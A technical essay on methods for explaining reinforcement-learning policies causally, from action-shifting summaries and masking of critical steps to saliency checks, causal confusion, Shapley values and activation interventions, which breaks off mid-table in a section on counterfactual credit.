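Suppose red heavy units are near the blue base half the time. The blue agent has a ranged unit 90% of the time when they are near and 10% of the time when they are far. The base's other defenders destroy a heavy unit in 40% of the steps when heavy units are near and never when they are far. The ranged unit has no effect on these losses. In the records, red loses a heavy unit in 0.9 × 40% = 36% of the steps when blue has a ranged unit, and in 0.1 × 40% = 4% of the steps when it doesn't. The ranged unit seems to raise the probability of a loss by 32 percentage points, although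 its true effect is zero.

Including the game clock doesn't remove this bias if heavy units can approach at any stage, and neither does the 95% rule, which guards only against chance. Adding the distance between the heavy units and the base as a feature would remove the bias in this example, but other details of the map could cause the same bias.

A simulator allows a better check. In one game state, the local graph implied that adding blue heavy units would reduce the number of red ones. Zhang and colleagues simulated this change, and a blue heavy unit did destroy a red one. But a single run doesn't show what would have happened without the extra unit. Testing that would require running the game many times from the same state, with and without the extra unit, and comparing the average losses.

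### Gradients of a transition model

*Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, a December 2025 survey that also contains new experiments, derives explanations from a learned model without drawing a graph. While an agent trains, a neural network f learns to predict the next state from the current state and action. The importance of feature i is the average size of the gradient ∂f/∂sᵢ, which measures how sensitive the predicted next state is to small changes in that feature.

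The pole's angle ranked as the most important feature in CartPole, and horizontal position ranked highest in the lunar lander. The researchers consider these rankings physically sensible. They also measured how much the importance scores varied between nearby states. The variance was 96% lower than for random scores in CartPole and 68% lower in the lunar lander.

Low variance shows that the scores are stable, but stable scores can be wrong. A method that always named the cart's position as the only important feature would have no variance. Random scores are also a weak baseline, because almost any systematic method will vary less. Comparing the scores with those from another explanation method would be more informative, as would testing whether changing the top-ranked feature changes the agent's action.

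Even correct gradients would describe the dynamics rather than the policy. The policy doesn't appear in ∂f/∂sᵢ and affects the result only by determining which states and actions go into the average. Two agents that visit similar states would therefore get similar explanations, even if one responded to the pole's angle and the other to its angular velocity.

For the delivery robot, a correct model would get the importance scores backwards, giving zero to the lamp, which the robot responds to, and a high score to the weather, which the robot ignores.

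Gradients of a transition model are better suited to studying the transitions themselves. Murillo-González and colleagues use a related gradient method to estimate the edge probabilities in their robot models, and judge the result by how well it matches the true dynamics and helps a planner.

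## How can disturbing a policy's actions show what its success depends on?

A graph learned from an agent's records covers only what the agent tried. An analyst with a simulator can instead disturb the agent's actions and see how the return changes. Kekić and colleagues do this to learn their two-variable summary of an episode, in which a single cause Z drives the return Y. The summary can show which kinds of episode go well and which changes to the actions would help. Its evidence is stronger for the variables that the disturbances affect.

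### Shifting the actions

At each step, the program draws a shift from a normal distribution with mean zero and adds it to the policy's action, such as a torque. It runs many episodes with the same sequence of shifts but new random noise, then draws another sequence.

These shifts are soft interventions, so the policy still chooses actions and can react to each disturbance. Kekić, Schölkopf and Besserve (2023) introduced the approach for scientific simulations in *Targeted Reduction of Causal Models*. They also favor shifts because if someone sets many variables at once, one setting can hide the effects of another, whereas the effects of several shifts can all reach the result.

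The effects of weak shifts can't be distinguished from noise, and strong shifts make any policy fail. For their control tasks, Kekić and colleagues chose the strength beyond which shifts would significantly lower the return.

### Two variables in place of hundreds

Targeted causal reduction learns two functions. The first, τ (tau), calculates Z from the states and actions of an episode. The second, ω (omega), calculates from the shifts how far they move Z. In the two-variable model, Z follows a normal distribution and

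Y = αZ + β + noise.

The model doesn't allow shifts to change Y directly, so it has to explain any effect on the return through Z.

A good summary responds to shifts in the same way as the real system. There are two ways to find the effect of a set of shifts:

1. Intervene, then summarise: run episodes with the shifts and calculate Z and Y from what happened.
2. Summarise, then intervene: take the undisturbed distribution of Z, move it by ω, and let the two-variable model predict Y.

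If both give the same joint distribution of Z and Y for every set of shifts, the summary has interventional consistency.

Suppose a cart on a rail earns a return equal to its final position, in metres to the right of the centre, as measured by a noisy sensor. A badly trained policy moves the cart halfway back to the centre at each of two steps, and the wheels slip at random. If we add shifts d₁ and d₂ to the two moves, then

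- P₁ = ½P₀ + d₁ + slip
- P₂ = ½P₁ + d₂ + slip
- Y = P₂ + sensor noise

All the random quantities are normal with mean 0. The starting position P₀ has variance 4, each slip has variance 3, and the sensor noise has variance 1. Without shifts, P₂ has mean 0 and variance 4, and Y has mean 0 and variance 5.

Let Z be the final position P₂. The policy undoes half of the first shift, so let ω = ½d₁ + d₂. Take d₁ = 2 and d₂ = 1. If we intervene first, P₁ averages 2 and P₂ averages ½ × 2 + 1 = 2, so Z has mean 2 and variance 4, and Y has mean 2 and variance 5. If we summarise first, ω = 2 moves the mean of Z from 0 to 2 and leaves its variance at 4. Adding the sensor noise gives Y mean 2 and variance 5, as before.

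Using ω = d₁ + d₂ would fail here because it predicts a mean of 3. This sum would be correct for a policy that never moved the cart, since nothing would then undo the first shift. The correct ω therefore depends on the policy as well as the dynamics.

The consistency requirement comes from research on causal abstraction, which studies when a simple causal model can replace a detailed one. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017) gives an example in which an average replaces each group of variables, and setting the variables in a group counts as setting their average. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) proposes stricter definitions, because a convenient choice of probability distribution can hide differences between two models. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) describes one strict version, which requires the models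 to agree for every value of the noise.

Targeted causal reduction requires only that the distributions match, so it can predict how shifts change the average return, but not what the return of a particular episode would have been without them.

### Fitting the summary

Exact consistency is rarely possible, so the program minimises a consistency loss. This loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions from the two calculations, averaged over all the sets of shifts. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Kekić and colleagues show that the loss has two parts. The first is large if Z doesn't move as ω predicts, and the second if the shifts change the relationship between Z and Y. The second part penalises a Z that merely correlates with the return.

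In one simulation, a ball rolls with friction between two valleys until it stops in one. The ball's position near the end best predicts where it stops. But the learned τ gives most weight to its position and velocity around the time it either crosses the hump or falls back, when a push can still change the outcome.

That version used only linear functions for τ, which can represent "the further right, the better" but not "the middle is best". The nonlinear version can represent both. However, to keep the calculation manageable, the program treats the distributions as normal and compares only their means, variances and covariances. A nonlinear τ can match these while giving Z a distribution with several peaks, which is hard to interpret and may not reflect real causes.

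Kekić and colleagues therefore add a normality penalty. They rescale Z to mean 0 and variance 1, then measure the area between its cumulative distribution F and the standard normal one, Φ:

penalty = ∫ |F(x) − Φ(x)| dx.

The program minimises the consistency loss plus a multiple of this penalty. In tests on small artificial models, the penalty helped considerably when the shifts were weak compared with the noise and made little difference otherwise.

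For the control tasks, the researchers represent τ and ω with sums of Gaussian kernels, which are bell-shaped bumps, because a neural network would itself need explaining. Each variable at each time step has its own row of bumps spread over its range of values, and the program learns a weight for each bump. Z is the sum of the bumps' contributions. A reader can view each variable as a heatmap of time against value, where colour shows whether having that value at that time raises or lowers Z. With 128 bumps per variable and step, a pendulum's angle, speed and torque over 75 steps need about 29,000 weights, but three heatmaps can show them all.

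Adding up the contributions makes τ easy to read, but it also means τ can't represent a combination such as "leaning right is bad unless the pendulum is already swinging back".

### When is there only one answer?

If two different summaries fitted equally well, an analyst wouldn't know which to believe. Kekić and colleagues prove that an exact summary is unique, apart from the scale and zero point of Z, under these assumptions:

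- Each state and action variable equals a function of its causes, plus noise, plus any shift.
- The noise in the states and actions is independent of the noise in the rewards, and has a probability density whose Fourier transform is never zero. Normal noise satisfies this.
- Rewards don't affect later states or actions, and Z has some effect on Y.
- The summary is exact for shifts of any size to every state and action variable.

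The proof compares two exact versions of τ. Both must give the same average Z under every shift, and with this noise, only identical functions give the same averages.

The control experiments don't meet the last condition, because the researchers shift only the actions. In the cart example, Z could be the position the cart would have reached without the second slip, which is P₁ plus the second move, instead of the final position. With d₁ = 2 and d₂ = 1, this Z also has mean 2, and adding the slip and the sensor noise again gives Y a mean of 2 and a variance of 5. Both versions of Z are exact for every shift to the actions, so telling them apart would require nudging the cart after its last move. That nudge would change the return but not the second version of Z.

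But both versions have the same ω. The average return under each set of shifts determines ω, apart from its scale, so ω is more reliable than τ when only the actions shift.

Real tasks can break other assumptions too. A simulator with deterministic physics adds no noise to its transitions. Motors have limits, so a large shift may have no more effect than a moderate one. The conference slides for *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain RL Policies* (Kekić, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) plot torque shifts of up to about 7.6 for a pendulum whose torque stays between −2 and 2.

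An exact summary also may not exist. The researchers prove that one exists for models in which all noise is normally distributed and the return is a linear function of the noise and shifts, though the states and actions can still affect one another nonlinearly. The pendulum isn't one of these models, since its reward falls with the square of its angle. The summaries of the control tasks are therefore approximations with no guarantee of uniqueness. The researchers conjecture that if the shifts cover only a limited range, infinitely many summaries can have a consistency loss of zero.

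### A pendulum with a better side

Kekić and colleagues first tested the method on ten random artificial models, each with nine causes and one target, built so that an exact summary exists. They used ten million sets of shifts per model, affecting all nine causes. With neural networks for τ and ω, the program reached a consistency loss close to zero and recovered the known solutions, which confirms that the training procedure works when the assumptions hold.

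The first control task was to swing a pendulum upright with a motor too weak to lift it directly. In each 200-step episode, the researchers shifted the torque during the first 75 steps and used the total reward from the remaining steps as Y. For each policy, they tested 100,000 sets of shifts and ran 100 episodes with each set.

For one policy, the heatmaps of τ separated two groups of episodes. Pendulums that started on the right and swung clockwise did better than those that started on the left and swung counterclockwise. This was unexpected because the task is symmetric and the starting angles are uniformly distributed. To check the difference, the researchers compared average rewards, which the slides give as −28.01 for starts on the right and −30.38 for starts on the left, each with a standard error of 0.04.

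The check is convincing because the simulator chose the starting angles at random, so the comparison is itself an experiment. This also means that the researchers could have found the difference without shifting the torque. The summary was useful because it showed them where to look, while the linear version missed the pattern. Since the physics is symmetric, the difference must come from the policy, and explaining why the policy became lopsided would require studying its training.

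The second policy often failed to keep the pendulum upright. The informative map here was ω, which indicated that more negative torque would raise the return, especially late in the shifted period. The researchers checked this by examining the pendulum's movement. The pendulum reached the top and tipped over in the positive direction, and the policy then applied positive torque to swing it through a full turn. More negative torque at the top would have opposed the fall. This finding depends directly on the shifts, because they changed the torque, but a stronger check would be to add negative torque at the top in new episodes and compare the returns. The linear version also found this problem, because a single direction of change was enough to describe it.

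### A robot that swings too early

In the other task, a simulated robot arm had to return table tennis balls to a target on the far side of the table. The arm had four joints and artificial muscles controlled by eight pressure commands. The reward for a hit was higher the closer the ball landed to the target, and the penalty for a miss was larger the further the ball passed from the racket.

The heatmap for the main swinging joint contained two important regions. In good episodes, the arm swung back before the ball arrived and forward as it arrived, while in bad ones it swung forward too early. The maps for the ball's position showed that the robot had more trouble with balls that travelled towards the outside edge of the table or bounced close to the net.

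To check the findings about the ball, Kekić and colleagues plotted 400 missed balls relative to the racket. More passed above the racket than below it, and more on the outside than on the inside. This fits the heatmaps, but a plot of only misses doesn't show how often the robot missed each kind of ball, since most misses would also be high if most balls came high.

Shifting the robot's muscles can't affect a ball before the racket touches it, so the findings about the ball come from the natural variation between launches. The shifts do alter the arm's movement, but the finding about the early swing needs more caution because a difficult ball might both trigger an early swing and lower the return. The missed balls don't show whether the early swing itself lowers the return. Launching the same ball several times in a simulator and delaying the swing in some of the episodes could show this.

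The data format also makes the later part of a heatmap harder to interpret. The arm usually hits the ball between steps 90 and 100, which ends the episode, while a miss lets the episode continue to about step 130. Zeros fill the remaining steps up to 150. Zeros that begin around step 100 therefore indicate a hit, so large values after that step may reflect the outcome rather than a cause. The early swing comes before this point.

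The linear version also identified the moments around contact as the most important, but it couldn't show which positions were good or bad at those moments.

### Replacing actions to find critical moments

Other methods replace an action completely to find out when the choice matters. For example, a Pong player can move its paddle almost freely while the ball travels towards the opponent, but a random move just before the ball reaches the paddle may lose the point.

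*StateMask* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) trains a second network to either keep the agent's action at each step or replace it with a random one. This network is trained to replace as many actions as possible while keeping the average return the same. Steps where it usually keeps the agent's action count as critical. Across ten games, the replacements changed the average return by 5.17% on average and by 14.98% at most.

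The researchers then attacked the agents at the most critical tenth of the steps. In Pong, the agent's win rate fell by 85 percentage points. It fell by 63 points when they used EDGE, an earlier explanation method, to choose the steps, and by less than one point when they chose the steps with the highest estimated return. The advantage was much smaller in some games. In Connect 4, the win rate fell by 35 points, compared with 33 for EDGE.

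The researchers acknowledge that the method can miss a critical step if two effects cancel out. For example, after the city resurfaces the short path, replacing the delivery robot's choice makes the trip 1 minute faster on a wet day and 2 minutes slower on a dry day. Wet and dry days are equally common, so replacing the choice on every wet day and half the dry days leaves the average return unchanged. The network could therefore mark the wet-day choice as unimportant, although it is the robot's one mistake.

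*RICE* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) simplifies the training by rewarding the second network for a high return and for each replacement. This assumes that a random action is on average no better than the agent's own. The assumption fails for the delivery robot on the resurfaced path, where replacing the wet-day choice raises the return. RICE identified critical steps about as accurately as StateMask and trained faster. But in the StateMask experiments, a network trained only to maximise the return gave less faithful explanations of poorly trained agents, which are often the ones that most need explaining.

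RICE also uses the critical states to improve the agent. It restarts training from a mixture of these states and ordinary starting states, because restarting only from critical states can cause overfitting. *MAGIC-MASK* (2025) extends masking to teams of agents, which share information about their masked states to find moments that are critical for several of them.

In *CARL*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) study language-model agents that answer questions by searching the web. They sample several actions from the agent's policy at a given state, then let the agent finish each attempt without further randomness. They define the state's criticality as the standard deviation of the final reward across these attempts. Of 294 states from 70 tasks, more than half were states where the choice of action had almost no effect on the outcome, while about 10% had a criticality above 0.4. If the reward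 is either 0 or 1, a criticality above 0.4 means that between 20% and 80% of the attempts succeeded.

This measure depends on how uncertain the agent is. The delivery robot always takes the long path in rain, so drawing its action again from the policy changes nothing and the criticality is zero, even though forcing it onto the short path would delay it by 3 minutes on the original roads. Redrawing shows where the agent's uncertainty affects the result. To find where a mistake would make the result much worse, we have to replace the action with a different one. Unlike ω, neither method gives the direction in which to change an action.

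### Nearby alternatives and merged causes

Shifting a policy's actions tests only behaviour close to what the policy already does. A different strategy may require coordinated changes over many steps, which independent random shifts rarely produce. If the table-tennis robot would do better with a completely different stroke, slightly shifting its muscle pressures is unlikely to reveal that stroke. Stronger shifts move the policy further from its usual behaviour, but they also make it fail more often.

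A single Z may also merge several causes. In table tennis, it combines the timing of the swing with the path of the ball, so "increase Z" doesn't describe a single intervention. *Phenomenological Causality* (2022) gives an example of this problem. Suppose X₁ affects Y₁, while Y₂ affects X₂, and someone studies only the averages of the two X variables and the two Y variables. Raising the X average through X₁ changes the Y average, but raising it through X₂ does not. A consistent summary avoids this problem for the shifts it covers, because shifts with the same ω have the same effect on Y, but an approximate summary may not avoid it.

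The linear version can learn several causes. Kekić and colleagues simulated four masses connected by springs and asked what determined the speed of their centre of mass in a diagonal direction. With two causes, the program correctly separated horizontal from vertical motion and weighted each object in proportion to its mass. It needed extra penalties to keep the causes from overlapping and to keep one from dominating. The nonlinear version would need similar penalties, and the researchers have used it only with a single cause.

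Image inputs are harder because a heatmap for each pixel would be unreadable. Kekić and colleagues suggest first identifying the objects or important regions in the image. Discrete actions need a different kind of disturbance because adding 0.1 to an action like "turn left" is meaningless. One could instead shift the numbers the policy uses to calculate each action's probability.

The method also needs many episodes. Collecting the ten million table-tennis episodes took about 3,400 processor-hours in simulation. A real robot making one attempt every ten seconds would need more than three years to collect the same number.

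## Which parts of its observations does a policy respond to?

Disturbing a policy's actions shows what its success depends on, but not what triggers those actions. In the lamp test, we could identify the delivery robot's trigger by changing the one thing the robot observes. An agent playing a video game may receive four whole frames at a time, so an analyst first has to decide what to change in them.

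### Testing a saliency map

A saliency map is a heatmap over an image that marks the regions that most influence a network's output. Some methods calculate how sensitive the output is to each pixel. Others blur a small region, or paint over an object, and measure how much the output changes.

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, surveyed 90 papers and found 46 claims that used saliency maps to explain agents. Only three of the claims had further evidence. One popular claim concerned Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks. Agents often open a tunnel through the wall, and because saliency maps highlight the tunnel, researchers have claimed that the agents learned to aim at tunnels.

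The maps come from changes that could never happen in the game. For example, blurring a tunnel in a wall doesn't produce a picture of an intact wall. Atrey and colleagues instead changed the state of the game and rendered a new picture from it. Before each test, they wrote down which objects the map highlighted, what the agent had supposedly learned about them, and how it should behave as a result.

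In Breakout, the bricks were shifted sideways to move the tunnel. If the agent recognised tunnels, the highlight should have been similar wherever the tunnel was. But the highlight weakened when the tunnel moved left and strengthened when the tunnel moved right, so it depended on the tunnel's location.

In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, saliency maps often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's character. Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed score in four ways, such as fixing it or replacing it with random values, without changing the rules. All four changes affected how much reward the agent collected, usually because it died early, so the policy did respond to the score. But the score's saliency hardly changed, and differences in saliency were only weakly correlated with differences in reward (at most 0.274), so the maps didn't show which changes to the score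 would affect the reward.

A third claim was that the agent watched for nearby enemies, because they seemed to be highlighted more strongly. When the researchers moved enemies closer or farther away, the highlights barely changed. They concluded that saliency maps are useful for forming hypotheses about an agent but can't confirm them.

In the Breakout experiment, the researchers measured the saliency highlight but not where the agent sent the ball, so the result is narrower than it may seem. An agent could aim at tunnels even if its saliency map varied with their location. Testing the claim directly would require moving the tunnel and recording the paddle's movements. Later methods measure the agent's response, either by changing one feature at a time or by searching for a change that alters the action.

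### Causal confusion

A policy suffers from causal confusion if it relies on a signal that merely accompanied the right cue during training. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) studies this problem in policies that learn by copying an expert's recorded actions. Suppose a car's dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. Braking usually lasts for many frames, so if the light is on in one frame, the driver is probably braking in the next. A policy that brakes only when the light is on will match the recordings well. But on the road, the light stays off until the car brakes, so the policy won't start braking when a pedestrian appears.

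Hiding the dashboard solves the problem in this example, because the policy then has to use the view of the road. A telltale symptom of causal confusion is therefore that extra information makes the policy worse. De Haan and colleagues cite another team's driving experiment in which only some policies received the car's past positions.

| | With past positions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting recorded driving (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
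| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The policies with more information predicted the recordings better but drove worse. Testing only on recordings from the same expert would therefore have favoured the worse policies.

To find the right cues, de Haan and colleagues train one network to act with any subset of the features. In each training step they hide a random subset, and the network's input indicates which features remain. With n features, this gives 2ⁿ policies. They compare these policies by running them and measuring their returns, or by asking the expert what to do in states where the policies disagree.

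*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) points out that these tests used simplified environments with a misleading feature added on purpose. It addresses a common special case, in which a policy infers its previous action from recent observations and repeats it. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) change an episode's starting state to decide which features to hide. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their method never hides a feature that the expert used.

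Causal confusion remains a problem. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes robot policies that base their actions on the camera's viewpoint and ignore their instructions. It notes that each known case has needed its own fix or expensive help from an expert during training, and that nobody has shown that a fix for one case works for another.

### Changing one feature at a time

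Agents that learn from reward can become confused too, if two cues always agree during training. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *ReCCoVER*, test for this before anyone uses the agent:

1. Find critical states, where the policy's expected return is higher than in any state it could reach next. These are often moments just before a large reward.
2. In each critical state, set one feature to a different value. Keep the change only if it produces a state that the agent visited at most once in its recorded episodes.
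3. Run the policy from the altered state for a few steps.
4. Run other policies, trained without some of the features, from the same state. If one of them does much better, flag the original policy as confused.

The comparison in step 4 is necessary because a change can simply make the task harder. If someone moves a taxi passenger's destination to the other side of town, every policy will take longer to get there.

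In the taxi experiment, the state included a description of the passenger that usually matched the destination. Gajcin and Dusparic trained a policy to rely on this description by randomising the destination feature during training. The method found 16 critical states and flagged four, one for each possible destination. In all four, the taxi had arrived and was about to drop off the passenger. It didn't flag the states where the taxi was picking someone up, since the destination doesn't matter then.

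Another policy learned to copy the car in front instead of obeying a traffic light. The method flagged one of the policy's two critical states, the one in which the car in front drove through a red light. After the researchers retrained both policies to use the right features in the problematic states, the method flagged nothing.

These results show that the method can find a fault that researchers planted. Finding an unknown fault would be harder, because Gajcin and Dusparic chose a few useful subsets of features in advance and examined the flagged cases by hand. They also ran the altered environments for only three steps in the taxi task and one in the traffic task, too few to reveal a mistake with delayed effects.

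Changing one feature at a time can also miss a cue when another cue is enough to produce the same action. Suppose a robot takes the long path if a lamp is lit or the ground is wet. On a normal rainy day, both are true, so switching off only the lamp or drying only the ground doesn't change the robot's path. The path changes only if someone does both.

### Counterfactual states

Another approach picks a different action and looks for the smallest change to the state that would make the agent choose it. The changed state is called a counterfactual state. *GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from Pacman in which the agent doesn't take the shortest path to a pill. It may be avoiding a ghost, or it may have failed to find the path. In the counterfactual state, the ghost is gone and the agent takes the shortest path, which suggests that it was avoiding the ghost.

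Searching for a small change to the pixels doesn't work well with images, because a network can change its output in response to differences that people can't see, and these explain nothing to them. In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021) therefore train a network to draw game frames from a summary of the frame and the agent's probabilities for each action. Training removes as much information about the action as possible from the summary, so the drawing network has to use the probabilities.

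To create a counterfactual state, the program takes a compressed version of the agent's internal representation of the current frame and changes it slightly, balancing closeness to the original against a higher probability of the desired action. The drawing network then combines the resulting action probabilities with the summary of the original frame.

In one test, researchers hid the player's ship from an agent while it learned Space Invaders. The ship's position never changed in the counterfactual images for this agent, but it did in those for a normal agent. This is the expected result, since the agent couldn't respond to a ship it never saw.

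Huber and colleagues object that this training does not directly require the new image to produce the desired action. They train a network to translate images from one group to another, like turning photographs of horses into photographs of zebras. Each group contains the frames in which the agent chose a particular action. The translated frame must look real, a classifier must assign it to the new action, and translating it back must recover the original. Because the classifier only imitates the agent, the analyst still has to show each new frame to the agent and check its action.

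### Impossible states and unseen states

A generated state may be impossible in the actual game. In the submarine game Seaquest, Olson and colleagues' network produced a frame with two player submarines, although the game has only one. An agent's response to that frame reveals little about how it plays the actual game. When 30 people rated Space Invaders images from 1 (completely fake) to 6 (completely real), the counterfactual frames averaged 4.00 and real frames 4.97.

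Olson and colleagues also tried using only real frames, which avoids this problem. They searched 25 million recorded frames for ones where the agent acted differently, and chose the one most similar to the current frame. This match often differed from the current frame in many ways at once, so it was unclear which difference led to the different action.

Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, compared generated states with states found by search. Their agent moved bicycles between five stations in a simulated bike-sharing system with 38 state features. A version of Huber and colleagues' method, adapted to work without images, generated states that obeyed three basic rules 82% of the time. One rule was that a station can't hold more bicycles than its capacity. Three methods that searched through states the system could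 reach obeyed the rules every time. The searches took between 35 and 191 seconds per explanation. The adapted method took less than a millisecond, after about 16 hours of training.

However, a state can be possible even if it never appears in the records. In the robot's records, the lamp was lit exactly when the ground was wet. A generator trained on them would learn to change the lamp and the ground together, so an analyst couldn't use its counterfactual states to tell which cue the robot follows. A search through the robot's own actions would fail too, because the robot can't switch on the lamp. Yet lighting the lamp on a dry day, as in the earlier test, separates the two cues. An analyst should therefore rule out states that break the rules of the environment, but not those that are merely rare.

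### Shapley values

Shapley values divide the credit for a result among the players of a cooperative game. When Shapley values are used to explain a policy, the players are the features of the current state, and the result is the probability that the policy chooses a particular action. Each feature's credit is the change in that probability when the feature is revealed, averaged over every order in which the features could be revealed one by one.

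With only a lamp and a ground sensor, there are two orders, so

φ(lamp) = ½[v(lamp) − v(none)] + ½[v(both) − v(ground)],

where v is the probability of the action when the policy knows only the features in brackets. But a policy normally needs all its inputs, so someone has to decide what it would do when some are missing. There are two common answers:

- **Conditioning** averages the policy's choices over the states the agent normally visits in which the known features have their current values.
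- **Intervening** keeps the known features fixed and fills in the missing ones with values drawn independently of them. Beechey and colleagues call this the marginal approach.

Suppose the robot responds only to the lamp, taking the long path exactly when it is lit. Half of all days are wet, and the lamp is lit exactly on wet days. We want to explain why the robot takes the long path on a wet day with the lamp lit. The probability that it takes the long path is 1 if both features are known and ½ if neither is, since it takes that path on half of all days. If we know only that the lamp is lit, the probability is 1 under either approach.

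The approaches differ when only the ground is known. Under conditioning, wet ground means that the lamp must be lit, so v(ground) = 1. Under intervening, the lamp is lit only half the time regardless of the ground, so v(ground) = ½. The credit is therefore:

- Conditioning: lamp ½(1 − ½) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.25, ground ½(1 − ½) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.25
- Intervening: lamp ½(1 − ½) + ½(1 − ½) = 0.5, ground ½(½ − ½) + ½(1 − 1) = 0

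Conditioning gives half the credit to a sensor that the policy ignores. The table compares three policies that behave identically on every recorded day.

| The robot takes the long path if | Does switching off the lamp change the path? | Does drying the ground change it? | Conditioning (lamp, ground) | Intervening (lamp, ground) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lamp is lit | Yes | No | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.5, 0 |
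| The ground is wet | No | Yes | 0.25, 0.25 | 0, 0.5 |
| Either is true | No | No | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 |

We can distinguish the policies by intervening, but not by conditioning. Intervening also lets us detect the policy with a backup, which we would miss if we changed one feature at a time.

Beechey and colleagues still prefer conditioning, even though in their example it gives a credit of 0.25 both to the arrows on road signs, which a car follows, and to the distances, which it ignores. They argue that intervening can combine features into states that don't exist, and that a policy's response to such a state has no clear meaning. They also argue that neural networks usually use every feature at least slightly, so a guarantee of zero credit for unused features rarely matters. *ReShap* (2026), a method for agents that choose several actions at once, also uses conditioning.

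Intervening is the better way to find out what a policy responds to whenever the combinations of feature values are possible. Conditioning measures how much each feature helps someone predict the action, which can change even if the policy doesn't. For example, if the lamp started to light up at random, the ground's credit under conditioning would fall from 0.25 to 0, although the robot had ignored the ground all along. The concern about impossible states is a good reason to exclude certain combinations, but a sensor the policy doesn't use is still not a cause of the action.

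*Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023), an earlier paper by the same researchers, shows that, either way, the credit explains the agent's decisions but not its return.

Exact Shapley values also take a long time to compute when there are many features, because the number of feature subsets doubles with each new feature. The bike-sharing agent's 38 features have about 275 billion subsets, so in practice a program has to estimate the values from a sample.

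### Changing activations inside the network

A neural network calculates many intermediate numbers, called activations, between its observation and its action. An analyst can intervene on these too, by replacing or shifting an activation and letting the network finish its calculation. If the action changes, the policy depends on that activation in this situation. Olson and colleagues intervene this way when they search for a counterfactual state, by altering the representation from which the agent calculates its action.

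Researchers often begin by training a small model, called a probe, to predict some variable from the activations. If the probe succeeds, they can decode the variable, but the policy may not use it. Suppose the robot's network has one activation that equals 1 when the lamp is lit and another that equals 1 when the ground is wet. The network multiplies the lamp activation by 1 and the ground activation by 0 and adds the results, and the robot takes the long path if the total is above ½. A probe can predict perfectly from the second activation whether the ground is wet. But on a wet day, setting that activation to 0 doesn't change the robot's path, whereas setting the lamp activation to 0 does.

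The probe might succeed even if the robot had no ground sensor, because the lamp activation matches the state of the ground every day in the robot's records. A probe trained on those records could predict wet ground from the lamp activation alone. Decoding finds a correlation between activations and a variable, and this correlation can be as misleading as correlations in the robot's records.

In *Compact but Moving*, Chen and Liu (2026) study what happens after an intervention on a recurrent world model, which carries an internal state from one step to the next. The model predicts the motion of two discs in a square box, and its state is 192 numbers. In earlier work, they found they could change a disc's predicted velocity by shifting this state once along just four directions. The model's predictions then followed the new motion for the next 12 steps without further observations.

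In three trained models, only 0.8–13.7% of the change (measured by squared length) remained in those four directions after one step. Chen and Liu then calculated how each model's own updates would move the four directions over time. These moving directions captured 86.9–97.4% of the change after one step and 87.8–98.3% after 12 steps.

To check that this moving part still affected the predictions, they restarted the models from the original state plus the change their calculation predicted. Across nine models, the restarted predictions kept 74% to 103% of the improvement from the original intervention. A researcher who looked for the velocity change only in the original directions would conclude that it had nearly vanished, even though it still affected the predictions.

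Interventions on activations can also create impossible states, which the network would never produce by itself. Chen and Liu compared their altered states with those the models reached after observing the new velocity directly. The intervention made the directions that most affected future predictions more like those in the naturally reached states. This shift was clear in two models but very small in the third.

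These experiments show what the model's predictions depend on, but not what a policy depends on, because every action was zero and no agent was choosing. For an agent that plans with such a model, an analyst could change the predicted velocity of an approaching object and see whether the agent still picks the same action. If the action stays the same, the velocity may not have caused the choice, even if it is easy to decode from the model, or the agent may have had another sufficient reason for it.

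## Which past actions were responsible for an outcome?

Someone investigating a failed episode may know what triggered each of the agent's actions and still not know which action caused the failure. To identify the cause, they need to know what would have happened if the agent had acted differently on that occasion, which is a counterfactual question in Pearl's hierarchy. Even a perfect interventional world model may not be enough to answer it, as in Nayebi's coin-toss example, because the model doesn't show whether the same chance events that made one action fail would also have made another fail.

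### Same luck or opposite luck

Suppose the delivery robot has to leave a yard through gate A or gate B. Each gate is open half the time, and the robot has time to try only one. Today it tried gate A and found it shut. Would it have got out through gate B?

If one switch opens both gates together, gate B was shut too, but if the switch opens one gate whenever it shuts the other, gate B was open.

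| How the gates work | Chance that A is open | Chance that B is open | Chance that B was open, given that A was shut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both open together | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| Each opens independently | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| One opens when the other shuts | ½ | ½ | 1 |

A world model learns the two middle columns, which are the same in every row, so it can't be used to tell the rows apart. Choosing gates at random wouldn't change this, because each trip still tests only one gate. A camera that showed both gates at once would reveal which row is right, because it would record the luck that was previously hidden.

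Sometimes the probabilities do narrow the range of possible answers. If gate B is open 90% of the time, it is shut on 10 days in 100, while gate A is shut on 50. Gate B must therefore be open on at least 40 of those 50 days, so the robot would have had at least an 80% chance of getting out.

### Infer the noise, change the action, replay

We can approach the question about gate B as we did the one about the robot's rainy Tuesday, by inferring the noise, changing the action and replaying the episode. If the record doesn't fully determine the noise, we infer how probable each value is. If both gates open together, we can infer from gate A being shut that the switch was off, so the trip also fails when we replay it with gate B.

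A simulator contains equations for its noise, so replaying an episode with the same random seed gives a definite answer. But the answer depends on how the programmer turned random numbers into outcomes. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) gives an example with four possible next states.

| Next state | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
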